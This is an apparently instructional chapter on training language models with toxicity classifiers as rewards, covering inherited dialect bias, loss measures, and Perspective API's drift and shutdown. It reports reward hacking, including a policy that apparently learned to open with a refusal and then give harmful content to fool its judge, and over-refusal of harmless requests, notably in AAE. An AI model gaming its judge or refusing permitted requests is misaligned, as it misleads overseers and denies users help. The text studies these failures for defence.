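Up to step 1,000, both scores rise and little else changes. At step 1,500, the second score has fallen by 0.01, which could be chance, but refusals have doubled and the answers have begun to sound alike. The team should pause and read the answers. By step 2,000, the reward is at its highest, and the policy is refusing more than a quarter of harmless requests. The team should stop, return to the checkpoint from step 1,000 and repair the reward before continuing.

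A reward that keeps rising is a reason to stop training if the second classifier's score falls over two or three checks in a row, or if readers find the outputs getting worse. A sharp rise in refusals of harmless prompts is reason enough on its own. A growing KL divergence or a change in length is a reason to read more outputs, since real improvement can cause either. If both classifiers have the same blind spot, their scores will rise together while the policy exploits it, and only the readers can notice.

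## Checking what the trained model has inherited

After training, a team needs to check what the policy has learned besides writing fewer toxic texts. The classifier that supplied the reward is the most convenient tool for this but the least suitable, because training optimized the policy for that classifier's scores.

Suppose a reference model writes 100 outputs: 10 insults, 20 harmless sentences in African American English (AAE) that the classifier wrongly flags, and 70 harmless mainstream sentences. The classifier flags 30 of them. One policy learns to replace the insults with harmless mainstream sentences, and another learns to replace the AAE sentences the same way. The classifier flags 20 outputs from the first policy and 10 from the second, so the second scores better, even though it produces as many insults as the reference model and no longer writes in AAE.

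In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues trace what they call circular evaluation through a decade of research. Researchers labelled training data with Perspective's scores, trained models on those labels, and then graded the models with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled. A model that had learned Perspective's errors scored well because the standard contained the same errors. Hartmann and colleagues argue this from the literature and did not measure how much the circularity inflated any result.

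Grading with a second classifier may not reveal the blind spots a model has inherited from the first. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* trained a separate classifier to filter a model's outputs, to avoid using Perspective for both filtering and grading. But it trained that classifier on comments that Jigsaw had released, so the two classifiers may have shared some blind spots.

### Loss and perplexity

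A test that needs no toxicity score during grading is to measure how well a model predicts text that people wrote. For a text of n tokens,

loss per token = −(1/n) × Σ log(probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

perplexity = exp(loss per token)

If a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, the loss is 1.50 nats per token and the perplexity is 4.5, as if the model had been choosing among 4.5 equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better on both measures. Differences compound over a text, so doubling the perplexity of a 20-token tweet makes it about a million times less probable.

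A trained model shows evidence of inheriting a classifier's blind spot if the gap between its losses on AAE and the other dialect is wider than the reference model's. A high loss on AAE alone isn't enough, because models predict the dialect poorly even before reward training. Yang tested nine base models, which had received no instruction or reward training, on reasoning problems written in both dialects. Their loss averaged 0.56 nats per token higher on the AAE versions, equivalent to a perplexity 1.75 times as high.

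### Steering GPT-2 away from toxicity

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, looked for such growth. They applied four methods to GPT-2 medium:

- DAPT trains the model further on harmless comments.
- PPLM trains a toxicity classifier on the model's hidden states, the numbers that represent the text inside the network, and shifts those states away from toxicity as the model writes.
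- GeDi adjusts the probability of each token with the help of a second, smaller language model.
- Filtering generates ten outputs and returns the one that PPLM's classifier finds least toxic.

All four learned what counts as toxic from the comments that Jigsaw released in 2019. Only DAPT changes the model's weights.

The test texts were harmless tweets in AAE, versions of the same tweets in mainstream English, and 1,000 other harmless tweets that contained identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 (0.74 nats per token) on the mainstream English tweets and 4.3 (1.46 nats per token) on the tweets with identity terms. It also rose disproportionately on the AAE tweets.

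Stronger detoxification widened the perplexity gap between AAE and mainstream English for every method. Before any steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, the ratio climbed to almost 400. That ratio comes from an extreme setting of one method, so it is a poor guide to a typical detoxified model. GeDi's default strength was even higher and made perplexity nearly infinite, so the main comparison used a hundredth of the default.

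Xu and colleagues blame the training data, in which AAE and identity terms appear too often among the comments labelled toxic. They found the same pattern with four methods, which supports this, but they didn't repeat the experiment with corrected labels. Part of the increase could come from the move from comments to tweets, if AAE tweets differ more from Jigsaw's comments than the mainstream versions do. But using Perspective to decide which tweets were harmless probably hid some of the increase, because it would remove many of the AAE tweets that toxicity classifiers misjudge, and detoxification may have affected those most.

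They also had each model continue the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 mainstream tweets for 30 tokens, and three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2. The workers rated the continuations from all four methods less toxic than GPT-2's, and those from every method except DAPT less fluent. More than 80% found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt.

Quality ratings were consistently lower for AAE prompts, with the largest drop in relevance. Workers judged GeDi's continuation more relevant half as often for AAE prompts as for mainstream ones. GeDi continued one AAE tweet with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The sample is small, and Xu and colleagues point out that crowdworkers often don't know AAE, so some may have misjudged which continuation fitted the prompt.

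### Filtering the training data

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, also from 2021, tested a larger model and collected more human ratings. The DeepMind researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web documents. They then trained further models on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. The last two columns in the table show how often at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

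| Training data | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Threshold of 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Threshold of 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Threshold of 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |
| Threshold of 0.05, plus a filter on outputs | 22% | 8% | 1% |

The researchers used Perspective for both filtering and grading, so they also collected human ratings. For each method, at least three of 49 annotators rated each of 300 continuations. The annotators agreed that the methods had reduced toxicity, and methods with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human toxicity ratings. Detoxification therefore achieved much of its aim, and the improvement was not just an artefact of the classifier.

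The outputs also stayed readable. Annotators' ratings for grammar and comprehensibility changed by no more than one percentage point, and those for consistency with the prompt by no more than four. Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers reported worse results. The studies used different models and prompts, and raters who see two continuations side by side may notice differences they would miss when judging each one alone.

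The DeepMind researchers then used tweets in AAE and in mainstream English as prompts. The Perspective columns in the table show the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The raters' columns show the average rating of individual continuations, where 0 is harmless and 1 is toxic.

| Prompts | Perspective, unfiltered | Perspective, threshold of 0.05 | Raters, unfiltered | Raters, threshold of 0.05 |
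|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 72% | 22% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Mainstream | 59% | 14% | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Perspective rated both models' text as more toxic after AAE prompts. The raters found similar toxicity for both dialects, and the filtered model's average was slightly lower for AAE. A team that trusted Perspective would have concluded that the model insulted AAE speakers more often, and might have detoxified it further. Each average covers only 100 continuations, with standard errors between 0.02 and 0.04, so the raters could have missed a modest gap.

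The researchers gave the annotators no instructions about race or dialect. They defend this partly by arguing that a language model has no identity and so shouldn't use reclaimed slurs, even where members of a group can use them safely. On that view, detoxification removes some language that the model shouldn't produce anyway. The researchers accept that this would be wrong for some applications. The argument also doesn't apply to ordinary African American English grammar or a harmless mention of a gay person.

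### What the classifier still flags

After strong detoxification, most of the high-scoring outputs were false alarms. One, a description of a Belgian-style ale with fennel pollen, scored 0.90 for toxicity.

After filtering with a threshold of 0.05, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". For the unfiltered model, the word appeared in 4.1% of such outputs and 0.7% of all outputs. The share of flagged outputs containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. There were far fewer flagged outputs in total after filtering, so these figures don't mean that the filtered model wrote about gay people or Muslims more often. One of the researchers read 50 continuations to see how many were false alarms and judged 32% harmless, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. Removing everything still flagged would remove some real abuse along with a good deal of harmless text about gay people.

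The next table shows how well two classifiers' scores matched the human ratings. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Method | Perspective | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Training data filtered by Perspective at 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Outputs filtered by the separate classifier | 0.35 | 0.62 |
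| Both filters | 0.17 | 0.43 |

After Perspective filtered the training data, its agreement with people fell far more than the separate classifier's did, as expected if using a classifier for detoxification makes it a worse grader. The third row doesn't fit that explanation, because there the separate classifier filtered the outputs, and its agreement rose slightly while Perspective's fell. Correlations also tend to fall when most of the remaining texts are harmless, because they differ less in toxicity. These results are a good reason to use a second scorer, but they don't show that the second scorer stays reliable.

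### Loss by group and dialect

Filtering made the model worse at predicting all kinds of text. With the strictest threshold, its overall loss was about that of a model a third of its size. The loss rose by 0.17 nats per token on documents that Perspective scored below 0.1, and by 0.9 on those it scored at 0.5 or more. The second increase was partly intended, since a detoxified model should assign low probability to abusive text.

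Filtering harmed some groups more than others, and it can create a disadvantage where the original model had none. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about female actors. Sentences about Hispanic Americans started with a lower loss than those about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), but filtering raised the loss more for them than for sentences about any other ethnic group in the test.

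Before filtering, the loss on tweets was higher for AAE (5.53) than for mainstream English (4.77), and filtering widened the gap. Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the mainstream ones. AAE makes up only about 0.07% of the documents in C4, and a filter with the same bias would remove much of it.

These losses and the human ratings measure different things, so a model can write fewer insults in response to AAE even though it has become worse at predicting AAE text.

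### How a small change in loss can hide a large bias

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* includes a proof that loss can miss even an extreme bias. It concerns a filter that generates texts until it accepts one. Let p(x) be the model's probability of writing text x, c(x) the probability that the filter accepts it, and ε the lowest acceptance probability for any text. The model and filter together produce x with probability

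p(x) c(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance rate. Z can't exceed 1 and c(x) can't be less than ε, so this probability is at least ε p(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives

increase in loss per token ≤ −(log ε) / n

Suppose the filter accepts every mainstream text but only a quarter of AAE texts, and the texts are 100 tokens long. Then the loss can rise by at most (log 4)/100, or 0.014 nats per token. The table gives this limit for other acceptance rates, along with the share of outputs in AAE after filtering if half were in AAE before.

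| Acceptance rate for AAE | Largest increase in loss per token | AAE share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.014 | 20% |
| 1% | 0.046 | 1% |
| One in 100 million | 0.184 | 0.000001% |

In the last row the dialect has vanished, but the loss has risen by at most about as much as strict filtering raised it on harmless web documents. This limit on the increase applies to every text, so measuring the loss on AAE alone would not expose the bias either. The filter lowers the probability of an AAE text once, as a whole, and the loss spreads that reduction over all its tokens, so the increase per token is smaller for longer texts.

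The same arithmetic works for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. In the earlier example, a reward gap of 0.20 with β at 0.1 reduced the AAE share from 50% to 12%. For texts of 100 tokens, the loss on the AAE version would rise by at most 0.02 per token, which a team could easily dismiss as noise. In a real run it might rise further, since all the outputs depend on the same weights.

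A large loss gap is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small one is weak evidence of fairness. To find out whether a policy still writes about a group or in a dialect, a team has to generate outputs and count how many do.

### Tests with a classifier as the reward

Both 2021 studies tested filtering and steering on models that were small by current standards, so they can't show how much of a classifier's bias a model inherits when the classifier is used as a training reward.

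Few published experiments directly test whether a trained model has inherited the blind spots of the classifier used to reward it. Lu and colleagues didn't measure this for Quark, and Faal and colleagues had no policy trained on an uncorrected classifier for comparison.

The closest recent test concerns harmful text that the classifier misses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained two chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters using Jev, a commercial judge that returns only a probability. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus Jev's probability that the response was harmful. Two judges not used in the reward, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, scored the responses during training. The researchers counted confident misses, meaning harmful responses that Jev rated safe with at least 93% confidence.

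Before training, Jev confidently missed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Llama Guard missed 15 of those 30 and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors had been independent, Llama Guard would have missed about 3.

During training, the policies did not exploit this blind spot much. By Qwen3Guard's count, confident misses fell in all 11 runs, and the drop was clear in seven. In the main run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. But harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so confident misses made up a growing share of the remaining harm. A team that tracked only this share would think the policy was getting worse, while the confident misses would not show up in Jev's scores at all.

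Lee and colleagues got worse results with two other rewards, which replaced Jev's probability with 1 or 0. Confident misses rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. But the success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a team that checked only this benchmark would have approved the policy.

With WildGuard as the reward, the rate of confident misses did not change when measured with Qwen3Guard, but when measured with gpt-oss it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of the two runs. Most of the responses behind the rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Feng and colleagues had shown that adding refusal sentences by hand causes WildGuard to misclassify responses, and here a policy trained on WildGuard's score appears to have learned to add them. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a team using it as the only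 independent scorer would have missed the pattern. Nobody checked these responses by hand, and the rise was statistically significant in only one run.

Independent scorers can also overcount harmful responses. Two people labelled 200 responses from the Jev runs. Of those that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had marked unsafe or controversial, they judged only 13.3% harmful. The two labellers often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Newer language models were poor substitutes, as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the ten confidently passed responses that were harmful according to the final human labels.

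A different experiment measured dialect before and after reward training. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained Llama 3 8B with a published reward model. They then gave it statements such as "He says '…'. He is", filling the gap with a tweet in AAE or in mainstream English, and recorded how likely the model was to continue with each of a list of personality traits. The association of a trait with AAE is

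average of log(probability of the trait after the AAE tweet ÷ probability after the mainstream tweet)

A score of zero for every trait would mean that the dialect made no difference. The original model associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with mainstream English. Reward training and two methods that train directly on preferences barely changed this pattern.

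This is some evidence that an outside reward model won't always noticeably worsen a model's treatment of AAE. The evidence is limited because the reward model judged general quality, and the researchers measured the policy's associations with speakers of AAE. A policy could stop writing the dialect while keeping those associations unchanged.

Faal and colleagues' study did not compare two policies trained alike except that one used a biased classifier and the other a corrected one, and that experiment is still missing. Without the second policy, nobody can separate the effect of the classifier's bias from the general narrowing of language that reward training often causes. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a related design to study gender bias in hiring. It adds controlled amounts of bias to reward models, uses each one to choose responses to 1,000 hiring cases with a female and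 a male name, and trains language models on the choices. A similar experiment could work for dialect, with full reward training instead of one round of selection.

### A checking plan

Until such experiments exist, each team has to test its own policy. The most informative test compares the policy with its reference model, using the same prompts and sampling settings.

The prompts should be paired by dialect or identity term, as in the tests of the classifier, and shouldn't include any that the team used in training or in choosing the classifier. Some should invite the model to write in the dialect, such as a request for a scene between two characters who speak AAE. These requests test whether the policy can still write AAE, while ordinary questions written in AAE test whether it still understands the dialect. The team should report the two results separately, because many users who write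 in AAE may prefer an answer in mainstream English.

The results in the table are invented. The last column is the change between the two models on AAE prompts minus the change on mainstream prompts. This removes the reference model's original gap and the effects of training that apply to both dialects.

| Measure | Mainstream, reference | Mainstream, trained | AAE, reference | AAE, trained | Extra change for AAE |
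|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token on harmless human text | 3.40 | 3.45 | 4.00 | 4.07 | +0.02 |
| Harmful answers, according to raters | 6% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 0 points |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 2% | 4% | 3% | 11% | +6 points |
| Answers that stay on topic | 92% | 91% | 90% | 78% | −11 points |

This policy has become safer for both groups of users, and the loss suggests that little else has changed. But it now refuses or sidesteps many harmless requests in African American English (AAE). With 200 prompts in each dialect and one answer to each, the six-point difference in refusals has a standard error of about three points if the answers are independent, so the difference could be due to chance. With 800 prompts in each dialect, the standard error would be about 1.5 points.

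Teams should also count refusals separately for each identity group, because an average over all groups would hide differences between them. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on a legitimate request, rewriting hate speech to remove the hate. The models refused more often when the original text attacked certain groups, especially those defined by nationality, religion or political ideology.

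The independent scorer must meet the same conditions as the second classifier that the team logged during training. It should preferably also come from another model family, since *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model may favour the writing style of the language model it was built from. Lee and colleagues' results with WildGuard show that two such scorers are better than one. Here too, people should read the outputs on which the scorers disagree.

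For AAE, those people should include speakers of the dialect, and they shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. Their instructions should explain how to rate the kinds of text that confused DeepMind's annotators, such as satire, neutral reports of crime, and abuse quoted by someone who objects to it. The team should limit how much abuse each person reads. In a survey of the DeepMind annotators, 62% said at some point that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

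Raters need to see outputs that the classifier passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose it flags 200 of 10,000 outputs, and 30% of those are toxic by the raters' judgment, compared with 1% of the other 9,800. The flagged group then contains 60 toxic outputs and the rest contain 98, so a team whose raters read only flagged outputs would miss most of the toxic ones. The team can still have raters read a larger fraction of the flagged group, as long as it weights the results by the size of each group.

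Finally, the team should train the policy more than once if it can. Two of Lee and colleagues' Llama runs differed only in random seed, yet HarmBench attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time against one policy and 15.3% against the other. If policies trained on two different rewards differ by less than this, the seed could easily be the cause.

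## Handling updates, replacement and shutdown of the classifier

A hosted classifier's owner can retrain it, replace it or switch it off, and a team's test results hold only for the version the team tested. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly and then announced it would shut it down, so most of the evidence about such changes comes from Perspective.

### How far Perspective's scores moved

RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective scores from before September 2020 to choose about 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. Luiza Pozzobon and three colleagues rescored the same texts with Perspective in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. The number of prompts that scored above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% decrease, and Hartmann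 and colleagues repeat that figure, but the counts give 46%.

The table shows the scores of the whole sentences.

| Toxicity score | Sentences, 2020 | Sentences, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | about 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | about 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to harmless, and 232 went from harmless to toxic. Many of the largest drops in score corrected obvious mistakes. A prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The largest rises were mostly in prompts with unusual forms of swear words, such as "bullshitters" (0.10 to 0.78). One of these prompts, "It kills me how mothafuckers be talking all that", uses "be" as African American English (AAE) does. Its score rose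 from 0.21 to 0.91, so retraining that lowered most scores can still increase the penalty on some AAE sentences.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the stored outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for only 13 models, but this caused 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had nearly equal results, so the 12-place move exaggerates the drift.

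The score for a detoxification method called UDDIA changed more. The UDDIA paper had reported the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all the prompts. Within months of publication, this figure had dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% for the same texts, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that explained the drop. The paper had compared new scores for UDDIA with scores for older methods copied from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA did worse relative to the others than before, and DAPT did better.

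Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023), in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, ran the same test on GPT-2 before and after a single update to Perspective. The table shows how often Perspective classified GPT-2's outputs as having each attribute.

| Attribute | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 39.5% | 39.4% |
| Severe toxicity | 36.5% | 5.1% |
| Sexually explicit | 27.9% | 14.9% |
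| Threat | 11.5% | 3.5% |
| Profanity | 41.2% | 31.4% |
| Identity attack | 12.5% | 2.8% |

A team that monitored only the toxicity rate would not have noticed the change. If its reward had penalised outputs flagged as identity attacks, more than three-quarters of the penalties would have disappeared.

### What an update does to training

These researchers measured scores and rankings, but none of them trained a policy with two versions of a classifier, so the effects on training are inferred from how reward training works.

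If the classifier is updated during a run, the policy starts training towards a different target. The reward may also jump even though the policy's writing hasn't changed. The average score of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.29 to 0.19 between 2020 and 2023. If the reward is one minus the score, a drop of that size would look like an improvement of 0.10. An update is unlikely during a run that lasts a few hours, but one could easily happen during a project that trains in several rounds over months.

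A finished model keeps what it learned from the old version of the classifier, even after the classifier's owner corrects the error. Under the 2020 scores, a policy would have lost most of its reward for the sentence about Semen Padang. If the policy had learned to avoid the club's name, it would still do so today. Nobody seems to have checked older policies for such learned behavior.

Repeating a run after an update produces a different model, even with the same code, prompts and random seed. This is why *Reward-Augmented Decoding* made its exception for PPO and Quark. Measuring the difference would require training several policies on each version, since policies can differ widely when only the seed changes. Perspective's users could not do this, because the service did not let them call earlier versions.

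In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the closest experiment, changing the reward on purpose. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy in four rounds. In each, they collected new comparisons between the policy's answers, trained a new reward model on them and trained the policy on that model's scores. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a much larger reward model supplied the gold score.

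When every round started from the original model, the gold score improved each round, though by less each time. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's outputs losing variety after so much training. Starting from a blend of earlier weights worked better on average but did not fix the worst runs.

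A corrected classifier may therefore fail to repair a policy that has exploited the old version, and restarting from the reference model is safer. The evidence is indirect, because the models were small and the researchers built every reward model themselves. They also trained each new reward model on the policy's own outputs, which providers rarely do when they update a classifier.

### When a shift in scores changes the policy

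The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows which updates matter. Each output's probability is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). If an update adds the same amount c to every reward, this becomes

π₀(y) exp((r(y) + c)/β) = exp(c/β) × π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The factor exp(c/β) is the same for every output, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, and the best policy stays the same. If the update changes some rewards more than others, the factors differ and the policy changes.

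When the reward depends on a pass mark, an update that shifts every score by the same amount can still change which texts are rewarded. For example, if the reward is 1 for scores below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, a text whose score drops from 0.55 to 0.45 goes from no reward to the full reward.

The table applies this to two equivalent texts that the reference model is equally likely to write, one in AAE and one in mainstream English. The scores are invented, and β is 0.1.

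| Classifier version | AAE score | Mainstream score | AAE share, one minus the score | AAE share, pass mark at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.55 | 0.35 | 12% | 0.005% |
| Both scores fall by 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 12% | 50% |
| Only the AAE score falls | 0.40 | 0.35 | 38% | 50% |
| Only the AAE score rises | 0.65 | 0.35 | 5% | 0.005% |

With a pass mark of 0.5, a score change that doesn't cross the mark, such as the rise in the last row, has no effect, but a small change near the mark can switch the result between pass and fail.

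An equal shift in scores is harmless only if it is equal on the scale the reward uses. Lowering two scores by 0.10 usually changes their log-odds by different amounts, so the update would shift log-odds rewards unevenly.

The formula also assumes that one version scores everything. Quark ranks new outputs together with those from earlier rounds. If an update lowers all scores by 0.10 halfway through, newer outputs will move into better quantiles only because Perspective scored them later. PPO usually compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward. After the same update, nearly every output will seem better than expected until the estimate adjusts. A method that compares several answers to one prompt avoids both problems if it scores them all with the same version.

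Perspective's real updates raised some scores and lowered others, including a drop of 0.86 for Semen Padang. A policy trained on the 2023 version would therefore probably have differed from one trained on the 2020 version under either reward.

### The case for accepting updates

Updates often repair bias. The sixth version of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier was much better than the first at ranking harmless sentences with "gay" below real abuse. Pozzobon and colleagues found that many of the prompts that went from toxic to harmless in 2023 contained "black", "white" or "sex". OpenAI reported that its 2024 moderation model was more accurate than the previous one, especially outside English. Hartmann and colleagues accept that changes in slurs and coded insults are also a good reason to retrain a classifier, but they object to doing so without announcing it.

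A team that freezes a classifier also keeps its faults. If the frozen version penalises harmless mentions of gay people, every policy trained on it will receive the same wrong signal. Its training data also contains none of the insults that people have invented since it was frozen.

A team can avoid both problems by keeping one version of the classifier for a whole run and considering updates between runs. It should test each new version before adopting it, since an update can correct some blind spots and enlarge others.

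### Names that hide a changing model

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change that can occur under the same model name. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but serves it differently, for example with new default settings or safety filters. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. Either can change the answer to an identical request. Providers usually reserve the right to make such changes and announce them, if at all, in documentation they can edit at any time.

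OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint, so rules based on the scores may need recalibration. For a training run, the dated name "omni-moderation-2024-09-26" is therefore a better choice than "omni-moderation-latest".

Leaving the model's name out of a request is riskier. In *Choose the latest Moderation model*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a request that named no model went to an older one, text-moderation-007. The response included the model's name, so a program can record the name with every score and stop if the name changes.

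A classifier's scores may not change often, even if its provider can replace the model behind its name. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked five OpenAI and DeepSeek systems. OpenAI's moderation endpoint stayed constant between its public updates, while the refusal rates of the four general language models changed. For instance, GPT-4.1 began to refuse far more requests about Israel, but GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint did not.

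General models used as judges can differ greatly between versions. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had two versions of Claude Opus review the same 24 research papers and told both that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers, and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Changing the instructions or the surrounding software moved a given model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points. Reviewing papers is a different task from judging toxicity, but a gap this large is a strong reason to keep a judge's version fixed during training.

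Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to notice such changes. They send a language model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, so they repeat the request and compare averages from two dates:

S = average over tokens of |mean log probability on date 1 − mean log probability on date 2|

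To decide whether S is too large to be due to chance, they pool all the measurements, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and count how often the random groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

In tests on open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. An hourly check would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 likely changes on 29 of them. The method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter supplied them. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether a change affects toxicity verdicts, so a team would still have to rescore texts that resemble its policy's outputs.

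### The shutdown and the archive of scores

Jigsaw set 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offered no direct migration support. It accepted requests for access and higher quotas only until February 2026. Unlike an updated classifier, one that has been shut down returns no scores, so no one can repeat an old training run, even approximately, without a substitute reward.

A shutdown or an outage can also corrupt a run in progress. If the training program treats a missing toxicity score as 0, every unscored output earns the full reward. According to OpenAI's guide, its moderation results can contain an error in place of scores. The program should pause when a score is missing.

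To preserve some of Perspective's behaviour, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets with it between 22 May and 28 August 2026. They obtained scores for 5,897,618 texts, or 95.7% of those they sent. Most failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The archive has six scores for each text, including toxicity, identity attack and threat. It includes RealToxicityPrompts, HateCheck, nearly two million comments from Civil Comments and the template sentences that Dixon and colleagues used.

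Hartmann and colleagues' archive of Perspective scores contains record identifiers but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets. Some social media posts may no longer be available. Perspective didn't report its version, so only the query time indicates which version produced each score. If Jigsaw updated Perspective during the three months of scoring, the archive mixes scores from different versions. The archive includes two separately scored copies of a German dataset with about 11,000 texts. If Hartmann and colleagues scored the copies on different dates, comparing the scores could reveal a change.

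The archive can't replace Perspective as a reward. A policy writes new text in every round, and a list of old scores has no entry for it. But the archive does have other uses:

- **Testing a replacement.** A team can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where it differs from Perspective, for example on harmless sentences with identity terms.
- **Converting a threshold.** If 12% of the texts in a dataset scored above 0.5 with Perspective, the team can find the score that 12% exceed with the new classifier. The two classifiers may still flag different texts.
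- **Training an imitation.** A local model can learn to predict Perspective's scores from the texts and then score new ones.

An imitation of a discontinued classifier may be good enough to roughly rerun an old experiment. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, trained a faster reward model to imitate the toxicity model from *Reward-Augmented Decoding*. When they steered GPT-2 with each model at the same strength, the average highest toxicity score was 0.160 with the imitation and 0.149 with the original, and perplexity was almost identical. But they had the original model's weights and could have checked the imitation on any text. After a shutdown, nobody can check an imitation of Perspective against the original on the unusual outputs that a policy in training is likely to produce. A good imitation would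 also reproduce Perspective's biases, so it makes more sense for studying old results than for training a new chatbot.

### Ten requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective's failures to draw up ten requirements for a shared replacement.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed version that people can cite, with a record of the model, data and measure behind every result |
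| Validity | A statement of what the score measures and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Input on who is speaking, whom they address and what came before |
| Uncertainty | A score that reflects how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests and results for every language |
| Independence | Open-source software that no single company controls, kept separate from the models it grades |
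| Transparency | Open weights, training data and labelling instructions |
| Legitimacy | A definition developed with affected communities, with their disagreements preserved |
| Accountability | Continuous outside audits, with published findings and repairs |
| Sustainability | Funding from several institutions, so that one withdrawal can't end the service |

If the classifier's scores were reproducible, the reward would stay fixed during a run, and open weights would let a team save its own copy of the classifier. A reward of one minus the score would also be easier to interpret if the score reflected agreement. If evaluation had to be independent, a team could not grade a policy with the classifier used to train it.

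But the ten requirements concern measurement, and a classifier could meet them all and still be a poor reward. None requires it to withstand a policy that generates thousands of outputs and learns from every mistake. A team would have to test for that separately, with a trial run and a second scorer.

Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's model versions and annotation guidelines, and to support a successor with transitional funding or by passing the project to a group that can maintain it. They point to Dynabench as a precedent for such a handover. This testing platform began inside Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. They did not build a successor or estimate what one would cost.

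### Keeping track of versions

The safest option is a classifier whose weights the team can download. The team should save the weights, the code that prepares the text and the exact software versions, because two copies with the same name can give different scores, as Hanu warned about Detoxify. Before each run, the team should score a few hundred saved texts and check that the scores haven't changed.

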